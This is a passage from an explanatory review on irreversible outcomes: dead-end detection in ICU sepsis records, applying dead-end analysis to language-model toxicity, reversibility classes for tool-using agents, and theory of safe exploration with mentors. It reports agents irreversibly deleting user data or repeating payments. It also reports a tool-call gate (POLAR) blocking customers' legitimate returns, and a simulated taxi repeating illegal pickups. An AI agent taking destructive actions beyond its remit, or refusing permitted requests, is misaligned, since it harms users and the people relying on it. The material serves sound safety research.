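A treatment gets a red flag if its Q_D is at or below −0.25 and its Q_R is at or below 0.75. A looser yellow flag uses −0.15 and 0.85. A patient's state gets a flag if the median Q_D and Q_R of the 25 treatments meet the same limits. The table gives the share of test patients with a red flag at different times before the end of their records.

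| Hours before the end | Treatment flagged, patients who died | Treatment flagged, survivors | State flagged, patients who died | State flagged, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 12.8% | 0.4% | 14.7% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

From these figures, Fatemi and colleagues conclude that more than 12 per cent of the treatments given to dying patients 24 hours before death were detrimental, with a false positive rate of 0.6 per cent. They also conclude that 2.7 per cent of these patients had entered an unavoidable dead-end up to 48 hours before death. Requiring the two networks to agree roughly halved the false positive rate at 24 hours, when each network alone would have flagged the treatments of 1.1 or 1.2 per cent of survivors.

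Red flags help predict death, since they were many times more common among patients who died. But four hours before death, 78 per cent of those patients were in a state without a red flag. The figure of 2.7 per cent represents at most eight people.

Even a low false positive rate produces a fair number of false alarms when most patients survive. If all the test patients had records of at least 24 hours, the rates at that point imply that the method flagged treatments for about 34 patients who died and 16 who survived. The true error rates may be somewhat higher, because the researchers chose the thresholds from histograms of the test patients' values.

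### What a red flag can prove

A state is a dead-end only if every treatment has a value of −1. The red-flag threshold is −0.25. Taken literally, that value means the best later treatment would still save three patients in four, and the security rule would allow a treatment with that value up to 75 per cent of the time.

Using the median moves the flag even further from the definition. Suppose 12 of the 25 treatments carry a minimum risk of death of 5 per cent and the other 13 carry 30 per cent. The median Q_D is −0.30, so the state gets a red flag, even though doctors could choose a treatment with a 5 per cent minimum risk. Fatemi and colleagues chose the median because the highest value is often wrong, especially for treatments that appear rarely in the records.

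There is a good reason not to put the threshold near −1. Networks of this kind tend to overestimate values, so a patient who really is in a dead-end may get an estimate well above −1, and a strict threshold would catch hardly anyone. But the guarantee then weakens too. If the network gives dead-ends a value of −0.25, the proof limits a treatment with an 80 per cent chance of leading to one to

1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8

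The policy could choose this treatment 80 per cent of the time, when the security condition allows 20.

The training method also makes it hard to read the values as probabilities. Deaths are rare in the data, so each training batch of 64 transitions included two extra ones that ended in death. This helps the networks learn what precedes death, but it raises the estimated risk where similar patients sometimes live and sometimes die.

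If any patient with a red flag survives, the flag does not prove a dead-end. Even when a flagged patient dies, death may have been avoidable, because a different treatment might have worked. Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading red flags as mathematical dead-ends, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the 2.7 per cent as patients on "unavoidable dead-end trajectories".

A low value alone doesn't show that a treatment was harmful, because the patient may be so ill that every treatment has a low value. To show harm, the treatment has to be compared with the alternatives. Fatemi and colleagues did this for 151 test patients around the time of their first red or yellow flag. The treatment that doctors gave had a clearly lower estimated value than the fifth-best of the 25 treatments, which Fatemi and colleagues take as a sign that better ones were available.

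Some of that gap would appear even if all the treatments were equally good. Of 25 estimates that differ only by random error, the fifth-highest is on average about 0.9 standard deviations above the true value. The timing is also ambiguous, because the estimated values began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, just as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. The treatment may have harmed the patients, but doctors also raise these doses when a patient is getting worse.

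Of the 151 patients, 77 survived. Before the flag, the survivors had similar estimated values and scores on a standard measure of organ failure to the 74 who died. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the two groups were therefore not inherently different and that treatment could have decided the outcome. But groups with similar averages could still have differed in ways not covered by the 44 measurements, such as how far the infection had spread.

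### Untried treatments and withdrawn care

The records contain outcomes only for treatments that doctors gave. If no doctor gave a high dose of fluid to a certain kind of patient, the network has to extrapolate the value of that dose from other patients. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) proposes reporting an interval for such unsupported actions, using a sepsis benchmark built from the same database. If a treatment has no comparable cases, its Q_D could be anywhere between −1 and 0, so a state with even one such treatment cannot be proven a dead-end from the records.

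The list of 25 treatments also limits what "whatever the doctors choose" can mean, because it covers doses of fluid and vasopressors but not the choice of antibiotic or the use of surgery or a ventilator. At best, the method could identify patients whom no change in those two doses would save.

In this data, death is the last recorded point for a patient who did not survive, including cases where staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. Suppose that 100 patients reach the same recorded state and that continued treatment would save 30 per cent of them. Families and doctors decide to remove the ventilator from 60 patients, all of whom die. Of the other 40, 12 survive. If both groups receive the same doses of fluid and vasopressors, the records show 88 deaths in 100 for those doses, although the lowest achievable risk was 70 per cent.

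Decisions to withdraw life-sustaining treatment may be common in intensive care. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, cite studies in which the share of intensive care deaths that followed such withdrawal ranged from 0 to 84 per cent. The records have no label for these cases. Fatemi and colleagues describe, as one piece of evidence that dead-ends exist, a patient whose chart mentions a move to "comfort measures only". That note shows the staff expected the patient to die, but the death may also have followed a decision to stop treatment.

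Ren and Liao tested how unlabelled withdrawals of treatment can mislead a model trained on MIMIC-III. They raised the recorded level of lactate, a sign of severe illness for which guidelines call for stronger treatment, in the inputs to a model that imitates doctors' doses. As lactate rose, the model cut treatment by about 15 per cent, then partly reversed the cut at extreme levels. A second model, which was not given past doses and gave less weight to common treatment patterns, increased treatment by about 10 per cent, although it scored worse than the first on the usual measures.

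They did not test the dead-end method. Changing lactate while holding everything else fixed also creates patients who may never occur in reality, and without labels they could not confirm that withdrawn care caused the first model's behaviour. But the result shows that a model can score well on these records while responding in a medically backward way. Networks that learn dead-ends from the same deaths could be similarly misled.

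The dead-end networks learn only from the outcome at the end of a stay, which is a noisy signal of treatment quality even with perfect labels. *medR* (2026) points out that a robust patient may survive poor treatment, while a very sick one may die despite the best care. In its experiments, a treatment policy trained only on survival or death did worse than one trained on the patient's immediate physiology as a stand-in for survival.

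### Looking at the worst tenth of outcomes

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) changes the method to give earlier warnings. Its networks estimate the whole distribution of possible totals instead of only the average. Each treatment is then scored by its conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst share α of outcomes (the worst tenth when α = 0.1). This score is never higher than the ordinary average, so the security condition still holds if the estimates are right.

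They also added a penalty that lowers the values of treatments the records do not support. This addresses the overestimation in the 2021 version, but it also marks rare treatments as dangerous.

When the only possible totals are −1 and 0, the new score has a simple form. If the probability of death is p, it equals −p/α, but never less than −1:

| Probability of death | Average | Worst-tenth score |
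|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| 5% | −0.05 | −0.5 |
| 10% | −0.10 | −1 |
| 100% | −1 | −1 |

With exact estimates, a patient with a 10 per cent risk of death would get the same score as one who is certain to die. This makes the new score a more sensitive alarm but a weaker indicator of whether death is unavoidable. It would rank patients in the same order as the average does, apart from ties at −1, so any better ranking has to come from how the networks learn.

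Killian and colleagues tested both versions on 6,188 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same hospital, of whom 836 died. The new version raised its first flag about 10 hours earlier on average. This alone is weak evidence, because survivors were also flagged earlier by a similar amount. The area under the ROC curve is a better test. It measures how well a method separates patients who die from those who survive across all possible thresholds, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

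| Version | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome, as in 2021 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Distribution of outcomes | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Each change alone brings most of the gain, and adding the distribution to a method that already has the penalty raises the result by only about 0.02. The 2021 method's result of 0.66 on the newer patients is modest for a system meant to recognise when death is unavoidable.

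### What outside validation would involve

Fatemi and colleagues did not test their method at another hospital or ask clinicians to judge its warnings. The 2023 study uses records from the same hospital and partly from the same years, so it does not show whether the method works elsewhere. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about treatments and say that the method is not ready for immediate use. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026), a related study, describes agents that were also trained and tested on past records, covering 47,144 stays.

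A trial on a ward would have to show doctors the flags without causing the deaths the flags predict. If doctors gave up on patients with a red flag, more of those patients would die, and the new records would make the flags look more accurate. Both teams say that hospitals should never use the method on its own to deny anyone treatment. They intend a flag to bring a doctor to the bedside while there is still time to act, which makes sense only if the patient is not yet in a dead-end.

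## Language models: text and tool use that cannot be put right

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token limits what the finished text can become, much as each treatment limits what can still happen to a patient. In *Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis*, Cao, Fatemi and colleagues (2023) used this similarity to apply the hospital method to text. They wanted to keep models from producing toxic language, which they defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

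The state is the text so far, including the user's prompt, and the action is the next token. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so the transitions are deterministic. The run ends with the last token, and the outcome is undesired if the finished text is toxic.

### Why the definition needs a probability

A patient is in a medical dead-end only if death is certain. Hardly any unfinished text is so certain to end badly, because a model can nearly always continue it harmlessly. For example, after half a threat, the model can still write that the speaker was rehearsing a play. People also disagree about whether a text is toxic, since that depends on who is writing to whom. Cao and colleagues therefore define a β-dead-end as an unfinished text that will end badly with a probability of at least β. Setting β to 1 gives the original definition.

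In one example, the prompt describes a cab driver yelling as he drives away. GPT-2 XL, an early language model, continued it with a death threat. The researchers then let GPT-2 XL write only the first few words before they switched on their method. The table gives the toxicity score of each resulting text.

| Words already written when the method took over | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
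| "I'm going" | 1.0% |
| "I'm going to" | 5.4% |
| "I'm going to kill" | 44.1% |
| The whole threat | 96.2% |

Even after the word "kill", the method found a milder ending, in which the driver threatens to kill "something". These scores are for single texts, so they don't measure β, but they show how a text becomes harder to put right.

The probability of a bad ending also depends on how the remaining tokens are chosen. With the best possible choices, it would be close to zero for almost every unfinished text. Cao and colleagues found this value useless for learning, because a network nearly always rates at least one of the tens of thousands of possible tokens as harmless. They instead estimate the risk under the average behaviour of the model that wrote the training texts. A high estimate therefore means that such a model would probably finish the text badly, but a good ending may still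 be possible. The example of the car with three drivers showed the same difference.

### Capping the probability of a token

A second, smaller network estimates Q_D as in the hospital study, with a toxic ending in place of the patient's death. The method again caps the probability of each token at 1 + Q_D. If Q_D is exact, this cap satisfies a version of the security condition for every β, so the designer doesn't have to choose β. When Q_D is estimated, the guarantee requires, among other things, that the network's estimate for every β-dead-end be −β or lower.

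Suppose that the model is choosing among three tokens:

| Token | Model's probability | Risk of a toxic ending | Cap | Probability after capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The probabilities now add up to 0.70. Scaling all three up in proportion would raise token A to 0.43, above its cap, so the missing 0.30 has to go to B and C.

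The cap has no effect on tokens that are already unlikely. If ten tokens each have a probability of 0.08 and a risk of 0.9, all of them are below their caps of 0.1, but together they make a toxic ending at least 72 per cent likely. A threshold ε, which Cao and colleagues added to adjust the strength of the method, deals with this problem. The cap becomes

(1 + Q_D − ε) / (1 − ε)

and the model drops any token for which this is zero or less. With ε = 0.3, all ten of these tokens disappear, while a token with a risk of 0.1 keeps a cap of 0.86. If ε is too high, there may be no tokens left to choose from.

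The estimated risks are hard to read as probabilities because the training data don't reflect how often the language model writes toxic text. The model wrote ten continuations for each of many comment openings, and the researchers kept only the most toxic and the least toxic. If 10 per cent of continuations are toxic, a set of ten will include at least one toxic continuation about 65 per cent of the time. About 33 per cent of the network's training examples would then be toxic, more than three times the true rate.

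### What the toxicity experiments found

The main test used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web. For each prompt, the model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective API, an automated service, scored them. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one continuation was toxic.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
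| GPT-2, unmodified | 83.2% | 32.3% |
| Ban on listed words | 76.8% | 27.0% |
| Discard toxic drafts, up to four tries | 32.2% | 5.3% |
| Token caps, ε = 0.1 | 60.3% | 16.8% |
| Token caps, ε = 0.4 | 18.5% | 6.0% |
| Token caps, ε = 0.4, and discarding drafts | 4.6% | 0.6% |

Banning words, which means evaluating each token by itself, helped little. This supports judging a token by how the text is likely to end. But discarding bad drafts also worked well, and it requires no theory of dead-ends.

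The same small network, trained on text from GPT-2 XL, also worked on GPT-3, a much larger model. On especially provocative prompts, toxic continuations fell from 53.8 to 4.9 per cent with ε = 0.3. Strong caps made the writing somewhat less natural. For GPT-2 XL, the same setting raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 17.5 to 21.6. In a comparison with an older method on 150 prompts, human judges found the capped text less toxic in 26.6 per cent of cases, more toxic in 15.3 per cent, and tied in the rest.

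These results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from early models without safety training. Later in 2023, the same researchers tested a 6-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. *Successor Features for Efficient Multi-Subject Controlled Text Generation* (2023) reports that telling this model to avoid toxic language was not enough, and that a faster version of their method did much better.

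By 2026, researchers had many other ways to reduce toxicity, including retraining the model and steering its internal representations. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) describes a method that needs neither retraining nor a second network. It makes small random changes to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, scores the resulting texts for toxicity, and moves the numbers in the direction that lowers the score. On provocative prompts, the method cut the share for which GPT-2 Large wrote at least one toxic text in three tries from 63.9 to 0.3 per cent. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 4.6 per cent, but the comparison did not include the token caps of Cao and colleagues. The new method also worked on newer models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.

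The figure of 0.3 per cent makes the method look better than it is, because the same service that scored the texts also guided the changes. With a different scorer, its texts were still less toxic than those from the other methods at similar fluency. The method takes up to 9 seconds per prompt, while another method takes about 1 second.

Both this method and the simple rule of discarding drafts work because a draft that nobody reads does no harm. The model can start again until somebody sees the text, but not after it has sent the text by email or run it as a command.

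### Rolling back the agent and rolling back the world

Many language models now work as agents that use tools, which are programs for tasks such as reading files, sending messages and booking flights. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, classify these agents' actions by whether their effects can be undone. They were interested in users who change their minds halfway through a task, but an agent that tries a command to see what it does may also be unable to undo the effects.

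They divide the agent's state into its context and the outside world. The context is the instructions, observations and reasoning the agent has collected, and a program can always roll it back by deleting the most recent part. Only some changes to the outside world can be undone.

| Class | Effect on the world | Example | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | None | Reading a file | None |
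| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Setting a flag | Usually small |
| Compensable | Another action makes up for it acceptably | Booking a ticket, then cancelling for a fee | Always above zero |
| Irreversible | Nothing makes up for it at a bearable cost | Settling a payment | Cannot be undone |

Programmers normally call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file meets that definition, so the relevant requirement here is that the action changes nothing.

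Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes a folder of survey data. If there is a current backup, the deletion is reversible. If the backup is a week old, restoring it loses a week of work, so the deletion is compensable if the user can accept that loss. Without a backup, it is irreversible. The agent issues the same command in all three cases, so the deletion's class depends on the state of the world as well as on the tool. The idea of returnability from the Mars rover example applies here to a single action.

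Rolling back the context does not bring back the folder, and it can erase the only remaining copy of a file that the agent read before deleting it. The algorithm that Zhai and colleagues propose avoids this by repairing the world before it shortens the context. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent restored from a saved state may repeat a request in slightly different words, which the outside service treats as a new request. If the request was a payment, the customer is charged twice.

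When a user changes a request, the algorithm finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request and goes back to just before it. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, the results were about as good as starting over, and the agent wasted 14.6 times fewer steps of finished work. The algorithm can't help if the conflicting action is irreversible. Zhai and colleagues argue that a better planner wouldn't help either, and that only different tools would. For example, if the delete command moves files to a recycle bin, deleting a file is no longer irreversible.

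They also measure how forgiving a task is by its reversibility ratio ρ, the share of available tools whose actions are idempotent or reversible. Their paper says that an agent taking n steps will on average take at least (1 − ρ)·n actions with an unavoidable cost, but this holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. With nine tools for reading and one for sending email, ρ is 0.9, so the formula predicts an average of at least ten emails in 100 steps, but an agent that mostly reads might send only one.

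### Refusing what cannot be undone

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, turned reversibility into a test that a tool call must pass before it runs. An expert first writes a catalogue that describes how each tool's effects can be undone. Before the agent changes anything, the program searches the catalogue for a way back and scores each step of it:

| What the catalogue says | Score of the step |
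|---|---|
| Another tool undoes the action exactly | w |
| The action can be undone under a certain condition | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool makes up for the action at a loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses something up for good | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Here w, between 0 and 1, is the expert's confidence in the entry. A route's score is the lowest score among its steps, and the program refuses the call if this is below 0.80. With w = 0.9, a step with a loss of 0.05 scores 0.855 and passes, while a step with a loss of 0.2 scores 0.72 and fails. The turbine paper also set a threshold on the lowest value along a path, but that value was a reward rather than an estimate of how well the action can be undone.

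Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Six language models each attempted 150 runs per business, with and without the check. The table gives the change in the average task score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Business | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Nemotron 9B | Gemini Flash-Lite | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
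| Airline | +0.182 | +0.111 | +0.110 | +0.109 | −0.073 | −0.119 |
| Shop | +0.029 | −0.100 | −0.033 | −0.026 | −0.242 | −0.209 |
| Telephone company | +0.053 | +0.038 | −0.053 | 0.000 | +0.020 | −0.060 |

Scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations, mostly for weaker models on the airline tasks. Scores dropped the most for the two models that did best without the check. In the shop tasks, the program most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods because these have effects outside the system, even though customers are entitled to ask for them. The harmless valley posed the same problem for the Mars rover.

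Even the gains at the airline may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test with Qwen3 8B, Kang and colleagues removed every catalogue entry except exact inverses. The airline's catalogue has no exact inverses, so the program refused nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full catalogue. A weak agent makes many wrong changes, so it may do better because the program blocks them. The researchers acknowledge that the task score does not measure prevented harm, and nobody checked whether the blocked calls would have caused any.

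Ding and colleagues examined 435 works on agents that keep information from one session to the next, and only 27 offered any way to roll back a mistake. That count includes correcting the agent's own records, which is far easier than reversing a payment. They point out that benchmarks with realistic tools score whether an action was correct, but not whether anyone could have traced and undone a wrong one. An agent that permanently deletes old files could therefore get the same score as one that moves them to a recycle bin, and training on that score would not favor the recycle bin.

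### Limiting what exploration can affect

A catalogue also has to be right about every action. If an agent has 1,000 commands and the expert has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of misjudging each one, the chance of at least one mistake is 63 per cent. Zhai and colleagues, for example, list fetching a web page as an action that changes nothing, but opening a link can confirm an order or cancel a subscription.

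The alternative is to limit what the agent can reach while it learns. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reports that it has removed live internet access from the training of its frontier models. In a closed environment, an agent can work with copied files, a mail server that doesn't deliver messages and a simulated bank. It can try any command, including ones nobody has classified, because the engineers can reset everything it can change.

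This lets engineers make one judgement about the boundary instead of many about single actions. A wrongly classified command does no damage outside the boundary as long as it holds. But a failure may make every irreversible action beyond it available at once, so engineers may still want to check individual actions.

The agent also learns less about the real world. An imitation mail server has no recipients who misunderstand a message or forward it to a journalist. If the environment restores every deleted file without lowering the score, the agent has no reason to stop deleting files. Similarly, the simulated taxi kept making illegal pick-ups because the simulator kept undoing them. The designer can penalize deletions that would be permanent in real use, but then has to work out which ones would be.

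## Unknown irreversible actions: what a learner can do alone and with a mentor

Outside a closed training environment, an agent may face an irreversible action that it has never tried and that nobody has classified as safe or unsafe.

### Two buttons

Suppose a machine has two buttons, A and B, and the agent must press one of them every minute. One button earns a reward of 1 per press. The other wrecks the machine, and the agent can never earn anything again. The destructive button is A in one possible world and B in another, and the agent cannot tell which world it is in until it presses a button.

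If the agent presses A first with probability q, its average loss over 1,000 presses is

1,000·q where A is ruinous, and 1,000·(1 − q) where B is ruinous

The two losses always add up to 1,000, so the agent loses at least 500 in one of the worlds. A single press would reveal which world it is in, but that press may wreck the machine. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of worlds to show that no algorithm can learn the right behaviour in both without prior knowledge or help. The proof by Chowdhury and colleagues about crossing ice has the same form, but their planner failed because its model did not show the risk of a fall, and a better model solved the problem. A better model would not help here, because the agent cannot tell the buttons apart before the first press.

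Planning for the worst case helps only if one option has a better worst case than the other. The two buttons have the same worst case, so a cautious agent still has to guess. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a test in which the worst cases differ. Two levers pay out 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, but in a risky world the 0.7 lever also has some chance of giving a reward of −1,000. If that chance is 1 per cent, the 0.7 lever averages −9.3 per pull in the risky world, so an agent that knows the set-up and plans for that world chooses the 0.3 lever. An agent that maximises expected reward does the same only if it gives the risky world a probability above 4 per cent.

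### Regret

Theorists judge a learning algorithm by its regret, the expected total reward of the best policy minus that of the agent. They usually want regret to be sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of steps. If regret after T steps is √T, the agent loses 1,000 over a million steps, or 0.001 per step, and this average keeps shrinking as T grows. An agent that has wrecked the machine is in a trap where it loses 1 at every step, so its average loss never shrinks.

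This is why most guarantees of sublinear regret assume that the agent can recover from any error. Other guarantees avoid the problem by comparing the agent only with the best possible performance from its current state. By that measure, an agent incurs no further regret after it wrecks the machine, because both buttons now earn nothing. Kosoy points out that algorithms with such guarantees for broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

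In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove a related result about agents that are certain to become optimal in the long run. Unless the environment offers near-maximal reward forever, such an agent has to keep trying everything. Eventually it either destroys itself or becomes incapacitated, by which they mean that it can no longer destroy itself.

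### Survival as a product

The agent can avoid guessing if it can ask somebody who knows. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give it a mentor who, on request, shows what they would do in the present situation. The payoff μ of a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The agent tries to maximise the product

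μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T

which is its chance of getting through all T rounds. A sum would hide the danger. Suppose one agent has a payoff of 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds, while another has a payoff of 1 in 999 rounds and 0 in the last. Both average 0.999, but the first agent survives with probability 0.37 and the second never does.

Regret is now the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, while the agent asks the mentor for help in an ever smaller share of rounds. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

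To learn anything from an answer, the agent must be able to apply it elsewhere. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If x and x′ are two situations, then

| μ(x, mentor's action in x) − μ(x, mentor's action in x′) | ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

In other words, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in the current one. The constant L limits how fast the risk can grow with the distance between the two situations.

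### Why a few questions are not enough

Even with this assumption, an agent that asks its mentor for help in an ever smaller share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor is certain to avoid one. Plaut and colleagues prove this by representing each situation as a random number from 0 to 1 and dividing that range into equal sections. In every section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk. The safe action can differ between sections without any pattern, so the agent can't use an answer in one section to infer the safe action in another.

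Take a million rounds, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1. The questions cover at most a tenth of the sections. Elsewhere the agent guesses and is wrong about half the time, which makes some 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake adds a risk of only 0.000025 on average, but the chance of surviving them all is about

(1 − 0.000025)^450,000 ≈ 0.000013

### Act when familiar, ask when not

The agent can do much better if the mentor's choices follow a pattern simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension of a class of policies, which is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. For example, the class of policies "brake if the wall is closer than c metres", where c can be any number, has VC dimension 1. At any single distance, some policies in the class brake and others don't, but no policy brakes at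 the longer of two distances and not at the shorter. In the impossibility proof, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension, the agent's total regret and its share of questions can both approach zero. The situations must not be concentrated too heavily in tiny regions. A stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, gives the same result for situations that an adversary chooses freely. The algorithm works as follows:

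1. The agent makes a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class and gives each policy the same weight.
2. In a small, random share of rounds, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. In other rounds, it picks a policy at random according to the weights and considers the action that this policy proposes.
4. It finds the nearest recorded situation in which the mentor took that same action. If this is close enough, the agent acts. Otherwise it asks, follows the answer and records it.

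An action counts as familiar only if the mentor took it in a similar situation. If the mentor has always braked near a certain bend, the agent may brake there without asking but may not accelerate.

Steps 2 and 3 limit the number of mistakes, and step 4 limits the cost of each one. For situations described by a single number, with L = 1 and constants and logarithms left out, the bounds work out like this:

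| Rounds | Distance that counts as close | Mistakes | Total added risk | Share of rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 1 billion | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 3.2% |

The total risk is lower in the run with more rounds because the agent knows the number of rounds in advance and sets a stricter distance from the start. However, the method requires a lot of computation. With a VC dimension of 3 and an accuracy of 0.0001, the list in step 1 may need about 7 × 10¹⁶ policies.

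### When actions change what comes next

The 2024 guarantee covers only survival, and it compares the agent with the mentor in the same situations. But an agent that acts badly may reach situations the mentor would never have met. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to Markov decision processes with rewards, irreversible actions and no resets.

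Regret here compares two separate runs from the same start, one by the agent and one by the mentor. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to Heaven, where reward is high forever, and the other leads to Hell, where it is low forever. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret over T steps is T − 1. Comparing them from the agent's own state instead would show no regret after the first step, because the mentor could not leave Hell either.

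The central step of the proof shows that an algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe also earns nearly as much as the mentor. The agent never looks at the payoffs, so the guarantee holds for anything that one might call a catastrophe, as long as local generalization applies. The proof can therefore treat any departure from the mentor's path as one. If R bounds the total added risk, and a departure costs at most 1 per step, the regret is at most

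(T + 1) · R

Because R shrinks as T grows, the average loss per step shrinks too. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for environments with infinitely many states and irreversible actions.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of variables n grows, because both the regret and the number of questions are of the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps. Ignoring constants, a learner running for a million steps would ask a question in 3 per cent of them with one variable, 53 per cent with ten, and 86 per cent with 44, the number of measurements in the sepsis records. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that a set of earlier examples could reduce the number of questions.

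Their agent is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor, but not to do better. Kosoy's agent can eventually do better than its advisor. It keeps a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor, and takes an action on its own only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best action at least occasionally. An advisor who picks the best of several safe actions one time in ten is good enough, because the agent can learn which action is best and then take it every time. The proof requires finitely many states and hypotheses.

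### Doing nothing instead of asking

Providing a human mentor for every deployed system may be impractical. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that can only act or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0, and the agent learns nothing from it. Acting means following an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to work in one familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from there.

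This agent also faces the two-worlds problem, since it cannot know before acting whether its world is harmless or harmful. Suppose L = 1 and the agent meets 1,000 situations, each 1,000 units away from the familiar one. In a harmless world, acting always earns 1, so never acting forgoes a total of 1,000. In a harmful world, acting earns −999, so a single attempt loses almost as much.

The agent can learn if most situations are less remote. The algorithm sets a radius equal to the logarithm of the number of steps, about 13.8 for a million steps, and always abstains outside it. It divides the space inside into small boxes and acts in each box until it finds that acting there does harm. The agent loses at most about 13.8·L from a mistake inside the radius, so it can learn from the mistake and make up the loss over a million steps. If 1 per cent of situations lie outside the radius, it loses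 at most another 10,000 by abstaining there.

Here a catastrophe is a very low reward, while in the two-button example it is a state the agent cannot leave. The two kinds of catastrophe have different effects as the run gets longer. The table assumes that the best policy receives a reward of 1 per step.

| Length of run | Share of reward lost through one error costing 1,000 | Share lost by entering a trap at the first step |
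|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 100% | 100% |
| 100,000 steps | 1% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 steps | 0.1% | 100% |

Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a run of fixed length. A trap is ruinous for a run of any length if the agent enters it early, but entering it on the last step loses almost no reward, even if the trap stands for a patient's death. A low reward counts in full whenever it comes, and its size can reflect how bad the harm is. A designer can assign −1,000 to a broken machine and −1,000,000 to a death, but two traps that both earn 0 look the same to the agent. When payoffs are multiplied, no later success can make up for a catastrophe, but all catastrophes count the same.

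### A helicopter that returns to what it knows

In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández had already built an agent that treats unfamiliarity as a sign of danger. The agent starts with a baseline policy that is safe but performs poorly, and it stores situations together with the actions taken in them. A new situation counts as known if it is within a set distance of a stored one. They set this distance to the average distance the system moves in one step under the baseline policy. The baseline policy takes over in unknown situations, much like the turbine's backup policy. In known situations, the agent takes the stored action plus a little random noise, and keeps the change if it leads to a better result.

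In one test, a simulated helicopter had to hover near a fixed point in the wind. Its state had 12 variables, and it had four controls. When the agent tried to copy the baseline policy by storing all 600,000 situations from 100 flights and always imitating the nearest one, it kept crashing, because small errors carried the helicopter into situations that the records did not cover. The copy became safe once the baseline policy could take over in those situations and the agent recorded the baseline's actions.

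The agent then tried to improve on the copy over 5,000 flights. The table gives the average reward per flight, where values closer to zero are better.

| Method | Reward per flight | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the baseline policy, before exploring | −85,130 | None |
| Exploration with medium noise | −36,020 | None |
| Exploration with high noise | −15,140 | Few |
| Evolutionary method that won a 2009 competition | −14,260 | Significantly more |

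Adding even more noise led to more crashes and no better reward. García and Fernández also adapted Geibel and Wysotzki's method to the helicopter, but it began to avoid crashes only after about 3,000 flights.

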